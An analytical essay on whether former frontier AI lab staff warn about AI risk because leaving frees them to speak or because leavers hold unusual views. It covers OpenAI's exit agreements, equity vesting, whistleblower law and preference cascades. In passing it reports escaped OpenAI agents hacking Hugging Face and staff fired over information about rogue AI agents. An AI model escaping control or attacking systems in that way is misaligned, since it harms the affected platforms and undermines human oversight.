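# Whether leaving a frontier AI lab frees people to speak or selects for unusual views

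## Two explanations for what former staff say

Many of the best-known warnings about advanced AI come from former staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples). Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and resigned in April 2024. That June he told the New York Times that he saw a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) by 2027, and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He described OpenAI as "recklessly racing" to reach AGI first.

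An outsider who reads this learns what Kokotajlo thinks, but not necessarily what people still at OpenAI think. The two common explanations for what former staff say have opposite implications for what current staff think.

Perhaps his colleagues mostly agree with him and cannot say so. The silencing effect is the difference between what a person would say in public if nothing were at stake and what the same person says while employed. If it is large, former employees are the closest outsiders can get to a candid insider. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately." Kokotajlo gave a smaller piece of evidence in his interview. He said that several current OpenAI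 employees endorsed an open letter he helped to organise but withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

Kokotajlo may instead have held unusual views before he joined OpenAI. He had already worked at an AI safety organisation, and some of the former employees around him had ties to effective altruism, a utilitarian-inspired movement that has come to worry about existential threats from AI. Such people may have been more alarmed than the typical engineer on their first day. Exit selection then adds to the difference if people with certain views resign or lose their jobs more often than their colleagues do. Fortune (2024) reported that of about 30 OpenAI staff working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August 2024, which Kokotajlo put down to "people sort of individually giving up." This shows exit selection only if the rest of OpenAI lost people more slowly over the same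 months. Finally, there is a publicity filter, because some leavers speak and find reporters to quote them, while most take another job and the public never hears from them.

Both explanations can be true of the same lab. Suppose the typical researcher privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent but says nothing, while a colleague who has always put it at 70 per cent resigns and speaks publicly. An outsider would be wrong to take 70 per cent as the typical view at the lab, or to conclude from the other researchers' silence that they aren't worried.

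A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that leaving changes people's views. Someone who leaves has new colleagues, a new audience, perhaps less money tied to the old employer, and a sacrifice to justify. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. *'We need more time'* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post he wrote three weeks later, in which he said "I now think that there's a terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years. The "now" could refer to a change before or after he left, but he also said he left because the stakes were so high, which suggests that the alarm came first. Geoffrey Hinton's case is harder to interpret because he gained the freedom to speak and reported a change of view at the same time. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg,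 2026) reports that he left Google in May 2023 specifically to speak freely about risk, and said at the time that he had thought general AI was decades away but was revising that estimate down.

Former staff do not necessarily become more extreme in their views after they leave. The encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* records that by November 2025 he had pushed his median date for AGI back to the 2030s.

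### How labs pay and bind their staff

Salary normally stops when the job does, but there are exceptions. According to HR Grapevine (2025), former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that the company enforces non-compete clauses (bans on joining a rival) of up to 12 months, typically while still paying the person's salary. So someone the press calls a former employee may still be paid by Google.

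Equity, meaning shares or options to buy them, works differently. A lab grants an employee a block of equity, which the employee earns by staying, a process called vesting. Most start-ups add a waiting period, or cliff, before any of it vests. The standard cliff is a year, after which the first 25 per cent vests, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025). Someone who resigns or loses the job in month eleven leaves with none of it. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025) reported that the change was meant to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested, which implies that the cliff had been making them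 cautious. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before its six-month cliff, but still held his OpenAI equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports, from Anthropic's stock-market listing filing, that holders of the company's options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026. About $73 billion of that had vested through service, and the remaining $46 billion or so depends largely on people staying. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by then, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, so at least four in five had been there for less than two years. The filing does not show how the gains are divided among employees.

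Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they have no open market, so staff usually wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises at a set price. Anthropic ran one in April 2026 that let selected shareholders, including former employees, sell about $4.66 billion of stock, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reported. Even after a listing, a lock-up agreement can stop shareholders from selling for a fixed period. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* notes that Anthropic's release schedule covers both former and current employees. Eligible staff may sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35 per cent after the annual results. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must fix the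 number, price and date of each sale in advance. Resigning therefore does not end the financial tie, and many leavers who criticise a lab still own part of it.

A non-disclosure agreement forbids staff from revealing confidential information, such as the results of an unreleased model, but does not by itself restrict opinions. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticising their employer, even using true or public facts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* confuses the two, using "NDA" for a ban on criticism. The confusion is understandable because a confidentiality agreement can contain such a ban. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who quit DeepMind in October 2026, found one in a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence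 Criticism*.

An exit agreement is a contract that a company asks a departing employee to sign. It may repeat existing duties or add new ones, and the pressure to sign depends on what the employee would lose by refusing. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's, which contained a non-disparagement clause, and was prepared to give up vested equity worth about $1.7 million.

How the job ends matters too. Employees who resign choose when to leave and can prepare a statement, while the company decides when to dismiss someone. Either can leave a lab with fewer people who hold a certain view, but a resignation is evidence about the employee's judgement, whereas a dismissal is evidence about the employer's. The two sides may even disagree about why the employee left. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. Dugan's *NYC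 Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that when New York City councillors asked about this in October 2026, OpenAI's representative Morgan Dwyer said she had no part in the decision and did not know whether that was why they were fired.

### Three kinds of statement, and what restrains each

Kokotajlo's interview contained three kinds of statement, which readers tend to treat as one. "AGI by 2027, at 50 per cent" is a timeline, a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. It means little without a definition of AGI. The New York Times described AGI as a program able to do anything a human can, whereas OpenAI's definition, as given in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), requires only that AI outperform people across most economically valuable work. A system could meet OpenAI's definition years before it met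 the newspaper's.

The 70 per cent is a risk estimate, a stated probability of catastrophe. It is separate from the timeline, since a person can expect AGI next year and think it will go well. Risk estimates also need to specify the event they describe. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Coxon told the New York councillors that humanity losing control to AI is "more likely than not", and that this could end in extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. These estimates describe different events over different periods, so the two men may disagree rather little even though their figures look far apart.

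"Recklessly racing" is an accusation against the employer. More specifically, Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the approval of a joint safety board, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Accusations are the statements that outsiders can hope to check against records now, and they also most often depend on inside facts.

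A non-disparagement clause covers accusations against a lab, and a non-disclosure agreement covers the details behind them, but neither plainly forbids a person to say "I think AGI will arrive by 2030" or "I put the risk at one in five". Hubinger gave his estimate under his own name while employed at a lab, and OpenAI's leaders were talking publicly about the arrival of AGI that same month.

In practice the boundary is less clear. DeepMind staff in London told the Washington Post that their lifetime non-disparagement clauses stop them from speaking publicly about AI's possible impact, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Read literally, a ban on criticising Google does not cover statements about AI in general. But "this technology could kill us all", from someone paid to build it at Google, comes close to criticism of Google, and a careful employee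 may not want to risk saying it. Google has told staff that it will not enforce the clause against people who leave, and British law voids such terms where they would block a protected disclosure, such as one that tends to show a legal breach or a danger to health and safety. A bare date for AGI would hardly qualify, but the clause probably doesn't cover it anyway, though the employee may want a lawyer to confirm that.

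Confidentiality can also prevent researchers from explaining their forecasts, even when they are free to publish them. A researcher whose timeline rests on an unreleased model can publish the date but can't discuss the model, so the public doesn't have the evidence needed to judge the forecast.

Some reticence comes from speaking for a company rather than from contract clauses. The speaker of the New York council asked each company representative to estimate the chance of the worst case. Dwyer, representing OpenAI, said that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of those was acceptable. Any figure she gave would have been taken as the company's.

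### What each explanation predicts

Three comparisons can tell the explanations apart. The table shows what each would look like if only one force were at work.

| Comparison | Silencing alone | Selection alone | Leaving changes the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's public statements before and after leaving | They shift | No shift | They shift |
| Former staff against what current staff say in public | A gap | A gap | A gap |
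| Former staff against what current staff say anonymously | No gap | A gap | A gap |

Readers most often compare an alarmed leaver with the calm public statements of people still inside. That comparison alone can't separate the three forces, because each of them can produce the gap, but combining it with the other two comparisons allows a rough measurement. Let $s$ be the amount by which staff play down their estimates in public, $b$ the amount by which the leaver's private estimate already exceeded the average, and $c$ the change that leaving caused. The leaver's public estimate then shifts by $s + c$ from before to after leaving. It differs from current staff's public statements by $s + b + c$ and from their anonymous answers by $b + c$. Subtraction gives each term.

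In an invented example, staff put the risk at 20 per cent on average when they answer anonymously and 10 in public. One colleague believes it is 40, says 30 while employed, and says 45 after resigning. That last figure is 15 points above what the colleague said before, 35 above what current staff say in public, and 25 above their anonymous answers. Of the 35-point gap, selection accounts for 20 points ($35 - 15$), silencing for 10 ($35 - 25$), and leaving for the remaining 5.

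Real cases are messier than the arithmetic, which assumes that everyone plays down their views by the same amount, that anonymous answers are candid, and that nothing relevant happens between the two statements. The last assumption did not hold in 2026. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai, who resigned from DeepMind that September, pointed to the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents as a glimpse of worse to come. An employee who stayed at DeepMind could have become more worried for the same reason.

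A before-and-after comparison is also limited to people who spoke publicly while employed. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, publicly attacked Google's contract with the Pentagon while he still worked there, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. His resignation over the deal became news in July (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). He was therefore willing to accuse Google in public before he left, but we can learn little from his case about colleagues who said nothing. A set of comparisons built from people like him would make silencing look smaller than it is.

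The direction of leavers' views is another test of the two explanations. Silencing holds back whatever is risky to say inside a lab, so resignations should mainly bring out accusations. They should have much less effect on short timelines, because lab leaders voice those themselves and employees with equity have no financial reason to hide a belief that the product will soon be enormously powerful. At a company raising money on the promise of AGI, the awkward view to express is that AGI is a long way off. If silencing were the main influence on stated timelines, leavers should on average give later dates than their former employers. If exit selection is the main influence, the dates depend on whether the people who find the lab intolerable think it is moving too fast, think it has bet on the wrong method, or include some of each.

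## What exit agreements and equity forbid

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a lab tying an employee's money to silence, because the paperwork it gave departing staff leaked. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which described the agreement that leavers had to sign. Five days later, Vox published a second report with the documents.

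### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Departing OpenAI employees received a letter and a general release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company. The letter, signed by Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave them 60 days to sign the release "in order to retain" any vested units, OpenAI's version of shares. The paperwork also forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed, so telling a friend "I can't criticise OpenAI because I signed something" would have broken it.

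OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees who signed it from criticizing the company and from disclosing that restriction, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed. If former employees could have said that a contract bound them, outsiders would have known not to read anything into their silence.

In practice people often had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". The documents were long and complicated, and a week is not much time to find an employment lawyer who can explain them.

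Companies that want departing employees to stay silent usually pay them for it, typically with extra severance, but OpenAI offered its employees only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Most people signed. One person declined and hired a lawyer. In later documents, OpenAI no longer relied on the threat to cancel his units and instead warned that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. He would have kept the units but had no obvious way to sell them. The incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity let OpenAI decide, at its sole discretion, who could sell in a tender offer. They also let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

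OpenAI has always said that it never took back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the threat didn't matter, because a company never has to carry out a threat that everyone gives in to. Suppose a leaver has $2 million in vested units and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would cancel them if they refused to sign. Refusing then costs $200,000 on average, and someone with few other savings would rightly count it as more than that. In return, the leaver keeps the right to criticise a former employer in public, which many people never want to use. I expect most people would sign under those conditions, even if they thought the threat was probably a bluff.

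### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that the provision on cancelling equity should never have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. Kwon told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

The signatures make this harder to accept. Altman signed the incorporation documents in April 2023, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. But a chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause, so his signature seems to me weaker evidence than Kwon's, which is on a letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence. For comparing leavers with their colleagues, it matters more that the provision lasted about five years and so covered almost everyone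 who left OpenAI in that time.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms, which typically stop leavers from recruiting their old colleagues. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork.

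Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees, because OpenAI kept the clause where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such mutual terms. The reporter behind both Vox stories later wrote in an online discussion that the exception applied to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably to Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI. If she is right, the release left out some of the people whose criticism would have carried the most weight.

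She also wrote that OpenAI did not reliably contact people who had signed before 2019, but did release those who asked. Others suspected that more former staff remained unreleased than she reported. A *warrant canary* is a company's statement that it has never received a secret demand for customer data, which it takes down if one arrives. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, applied the idea to former staff and pointed out how few of them had publicly confirmed their release. The reporter replied that the overwhelming majority of people who got the email made no immediate public comment. I find that plausible, and it suggests that most leavers stay quiet even when they are free to speak.

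Share sales were also unresolved. Asked whether it would exclude former staff from tender offers, OpenAI told Vox that they had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That left open whether what they had signed or said could affect their ability to sell. CNBC reported the following month that OpenAI would let former staff sell on the same terms as current staff.

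### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, before any of this was public, so he didn't know OpenAI would back down when he refused to sign. He explained his decision in a discussion that simeon_c, a user of the forum LessWrong, had started to raise money for him. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He said the equity was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

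At first he gave no dollar figure, writing that it was unclear how to value the equity. TIME later put it at about $2 million, slightly more than the estimate he gave the New York Times.

He kept his vested equity, though many accounts imply that he lost it. In Piper's first report he confirmed that he had to surrender it, as he believed at the time. Later that May he confirmed that he still had it, and OpenAI's promise of 23 May explicitly covered people who had not signed. simeon_c credits Piper's reporting with making OpenAI give his equity units back, while OpenAI says it never cancelled any.

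Whatever the outcome, he refused to sign believing that he was giving up most of what his family owned, so he very likely meant what he said about OpenAI. His refusal is also evidence that he is unusual. While the terms were in force, leavers who signed put their equity at risk if they openly criticised OpenAI, so the only ones who could criticise it without that risk were those who had refused to sign and accepted that they might lose their equity. Someone prepared to do that is probably much more worried than the average leaver. The contract therefore silenced some leavers and selected which ones the public heard, so critics from that period will look more extreme than leavers in general.

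If the exit terms were holding people back, some of those who had signed should have spoken once OpenAI released them from those terms, and at least one did. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement only to avoid losing his vested equity. On 4 June, twelve days after the release, he signed "A Right to Warn", an open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise, under his own name. One case can't show how many others were waiting to speak. Hundreds of people had left OpenAI by then, and NZ Herald names only five former OpenAI employees in the group behind the letter.

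The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding vested benefits. They wrote that confidentiality terms block them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also wanted a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. Much of what worries these employees is legal, and Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the group without charge, told the New York Times that traditional whistleblower protections usually apply to reports of illegal activity.

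### What other labs have used

Anthropic's case is milder than OpenAI's. In mid-2024 a forum user alleged that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly in July that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the terms since June. He also said that people who had signed were free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

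That last promise clearly covers a former employee who wants to say that Anthropic's models are dangerous, but it may not cover one who wants to say that its managers mislead investors. The promise seems good enough for warnings about AI risk, which are what most of the public argument is about. Someone who turned down severance on leaving Anthropic lost extra money the company had offered, whereas someone leaving OpenAI stood to lose something they had already earned.

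Google DeepMind employees may already be bound by the restriction before they leave, as Andreas Kirsch was, so refusing to sign anything when leaving, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, would not remove it. Google has promised not to enforce the clause against people who leave, but the clause remains in place.

Meta has enforced a clause of this kind, though not against an AI researcher. In March 2025 it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her memoir about the company. The ruling rested on a non-disparagement term in her severance agreement, which Meta was enforcing more than seven years after she left in 2017. As far as is publicly known, nobody has leaked comparable exit documents from xAI, so little can be said about its terms.

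### What the law protects

Whistleblower law overrides some of these contracts, but mainly when the employee reports to an official. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive the rewards that US law offers whistleblowers. SEC rules prohibit companies from impeding reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule doesn't protect an employee who talks to a newspaper, or whose concern is unrelated to securities law.

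California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

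SB 53 addresses Lessig's complaint because it protects disclosures even when the danger isn't illegal. But it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and informally learns something alarming might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

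The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would extend protection nationwide. It would cover people who report dangers or security vulnerabilities in AI systems, as well as breaches of the law, and would prevent employers from making staff sign the protection away.

In the European Union, the whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including people who have left the job where they learned of the breach. Since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. It does not protect someone whose concern is that a lab is being reckless in ways the law allows.

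These laws protect people who report facts, such as a failed safety test or a hidden incident, but do little for someone who only wants to publish a forecast.

### Evidence that such clauses suppress speech

The OpenAI episode shows that people signed, but not how much they would otherwise have said. Labour economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr have tried to measure this in ordinary workplaces, using laws that California, Illinois and New Jersey passed around 2019 and 2020. The laws stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to conceal unlawful conduct such as harassment. Most other states made no such change.

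Their data came from Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers. A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because reviews might have become harsher everywhere for other reasons. So the design is a difference in differences. If $\bar{R}$ is the average rating that workers give, the estimated effect of the law is

$$(\bar{R}_{\text{after}} - \bar{R}_{\text{before}})_{\text{law}} - (\bar{R}_{\text{after}} - \bar{R}_{\text{before}})_{\text{no law}}$$

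If ratings fell from 3.5 to 3.3 in the states with new laws and from 3.5 to 3.4 elsewhere (invented numbers), 0.1 of the fall would be attributed to the laws. The study found that reviews did become more critical where the laws had narrowed the agreements, as we would expect if broad agreements had been keeping complaints out of public view.

I think the study is decent evidence that contracts suppress accusations but rather little evidence that they suppress forecasts, because it is about complaints against employers. Glassdoor reviews are also anonymous, whereas a former frontier lab researcher usually speaks under their own name in a field where people tend to know each other. The method also assumes that reviews in both groups of states would otherwise have moved in parallel. This may not hold, because the laws came out of the same public anger about workplace harassment that was making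 people more willing to complain, and that anger may have been stronger in the states that legislated.

Starr, with J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, also found that workers who had signed non-compete clauses were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts would not enforce the clause. People seem to act on what they signed, or on what they think their employer might do, more than on what a judge would decide. If that is true of criticism as well, Google's promise not to enforce its clause will free fewer people to speak than deleting the clause would.

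### What still binds people who leave

OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, but the confidentiality agreement that staff sign when they join stayed in place. Kokotajlo pointed this out, writing that he had taken on no new obligations by leaving but was "still not completely free to speak". In the same discussion, one commenter reported meeting many people who seemed constrained by non-disclosure agreements even without a ban on criticism, because they found the legal line unclear and so shared almost nothing about the organisation. Another commenter, who thought he had signed at least three OpenAI agreements as a short-term worker and visitor, considered them reasonable. Both could be right, since an agreement for a guest lecture and one for a full-time researcher can differ greatly in scope.

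Unvested shares stop mattering when someone leaves. Coxon, who gave his up when he left Anthropic, told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Vested shares that a former employee can't yet sell can still matter. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, had posted that the frontier labs were overvalued and that his old colleagues should sell in tender offers if they could. He was stuck with about $700,000 in shares himself, so owning equity doesn't stop everyone from saying things that could lower its price. But "overvalued" is a milder criticism than "reckless", and Ho's post also gave his former colleagues useful advice.

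The planned stock market listings will weaken this kind of pressure. While a lab is private, it decides who can sell shares and when, which is the power OpenAI threatened to use. Once its shares trade publicly and the lock-up has ended, a former employee can sell without the lab's goodwill. Until they sell, they still have a financial reason not to frighten investors, but that puts much less pressure on them than a company with absolute discretion over most of their savings.

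These terms count against the view that leaving frees people to speak. Until May 2024, people who resigned from OpenAI and signed the release were under a lifelong ban, with their savings at stake. Vox reported that news of the terms caused an uproar inside the company, which suggests that many current staff had not known about them. If so, the terms can't have kept those people quiet while they were employed. The terms restricted people who had already left, whereas the silencing explanation requires that people be restricted until they leave.

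Restrictions on leavers also bias the three comparisons described earlier, in which $s$ stood for silencing, $b$ for selection and $c$ for the change that leaving caused. If a leaver still holds back by an amount $r$, the shift from before to after leaving becomes $s + c - r$. The gap with what current staff say in public becomes $s + b + c - r$, and the gap with their anonymous answers becomes $b + c - r$. Subtracting the first comparison from the second still gives $b$, and subtracting the third from the second still gives $s$, because $r$ cancels. The estimate of $c$, however, is too low by $r$.

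In the earlier invented example, a colleague who privately put the risk at 40 per cent said 30 while employed and 45 after resigning, and 5 points of that increase came from leaving. If a contract or unsold shares made the same person say 40 instead of 45, the calculation would still attribute 20 points to selection and 10 to silencing, but none to leaving. An observer would wrongly conclude that resigning had not changed the person's mind.

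$r$ is probably small for risk estimates and timelines, since few of these contracts plainly cover them. It could be large for accusations, and the comparisons leave out the most extreme cases, because people who signed and then said nothing made no public statement to compare.

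## Why current staff stay quiet without a contract

Current staff also have reasons to keep quiet that don't come from a contract. Only some of these reasons disappear when a person resigns, so leaving a lab frees people less than it might seem to.

### Five informal restraints

Labs hire from a small social world. Three of the six members of Coxon's British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, ended up at AI labs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Someone who publicly calls a lab reckless is therefore accusing friends, some of whom share the worry and work on it full-time. This loyalty outlasts the job. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, he wrote of constant pressures "to set aside what matters most", but PC Gamer quotes him as having seen the same thing in himself and in society at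 large, so his criticism did not single out anyone at Anthropic.

Current staff may stay quiet to keep their influence. A researcher who attends the meeting where a lab decides whether to release a model can argue for delay, but may not be invited again after criticising the lab in public. Senior people have the most influence to lose, which may be why Coxon named executives and senior researchers as the people who soften their phrasing "to sound sensible". Axios reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Coxon and Marks are both right, the most worried people at a lab also understate their worry the most. An outsider who compares a former employee with the lab's leaders would then mistake the former employee's views for unusual ones. Resigning removes this restraint,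 because former employees no longer have influence inside the lab to protect.

Speaking out can also damage a career. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a researcher who embarrasses one may find the others wary of hiring them. A current employer can retaliate in ways much milder than dismissal, such as assigning a dull project or withholding a promotion, which makes the retaliation hard to prove. Leaving for a rival lab removes little of this risk. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, which removes most of it, but some AI enthusiasts then described his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies.

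Communications rules can also keep staff quiet. Large companies commonly let only certain people speak for them and leave everyone else to judge where a personal opinion becomes a company statement. Marks dealt with this by writing that he was posting in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing that June. US securities law limits what a company may say in public before it sells shares, which gives its lawyers a reason to want all staff to stay quiet. Marks and Hubinger posted during that period anyway, so either Anthropic's rules allowed it or they chose not to ask permission.

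The last restraint is the belief that a rival would do worse. Coxon wrote of his Anthropic colleagues that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argues that researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Marks also gave fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason companies keep building.

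Someone who believes this has a reason to keep quiet even if nobody would punish them for speaking. Criticism might drive recruits, customers or political goodwill from the more careful lab to one they trust less. A person may also resign because they are too worried to go on working at Anthropic and still prefer that it win. Coxon had come to doubt this reasoning. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead.

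### Preference falsification and cascades

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view that differs from the one a person holds privately. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) presents the theory of public opinion he built on this idea. In his account, people weigh the satisfaction of saying what they think against the social penalty for saying it, which depends on how many others have already spoken.

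Suppose a researcher puts a value $e$ on speaking frankly, and speaking costs $c(n)$ when $n$ colleagues have already done so. The cost falls as $n$ rises, because a lab can sideline one critic more easily than fifty. The researcher speaks once

$$c(n) \le e$$

and the smallest $n$ for which this holds is that person's threshold.

Suppose ten researchers all privately think their lab is moving too fast, but each will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks, but everyone else needs at least two others to have spoken, so nobody follows. An outsider would see one person with an unusual view and nine who seem content. If one of the two people with threshold 2 were slightly bolder and needed only one earlier speaker, that person would speak, then the next, and so on until all ten had spoken,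 without anyone's opinion of the lab changing. Kuran used this mechanism, called a cascade, to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part in them.

People can also falsify their views in the other direction. After a cascade, it may be awkward to say that the danger is exaggerated, and people who think so may pretend to agree with the warnings. Once a chief executive has endorsed a warning, an employee's agreement with it is weaker evidence of what that employee believes.

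Kuran's theory fits the labs imperfectly. His citizens don't know how many of their neighbours agree with them, but Coxon told WIRED he had heard colleagues inside Anthropic say "crunch time" and "endgame", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*. People who talk like that in the office already know what their colleagues think, so a public resignation couldn't tell them much about each other. It could show them how the company and the press would react, and it gave them something to respond to. Writing "Jacob is correct here" takes less nerve than going first. Learning what colleagues think may matter more at OpenAI, where Coxon thought that many staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes."

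### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people admit this more openly in private than to the press.

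Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave the estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that current models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) act as its developers intend. Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

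This looks like the start of a cascade. Nolan notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time key people still at the company publicly endorsed the warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and within days the heads of rival labs agreed that development should slow.

Plenty of people had spoken out before Coxon did. Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes, Axios reported. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same as Coxon, and thought this time differed mainly in the reach of his post and the political mood. Anthropic told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged the dangers, a response that eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher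 Quits* repeated. Even Hubinger's figure was not far from the norm in his field. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI.

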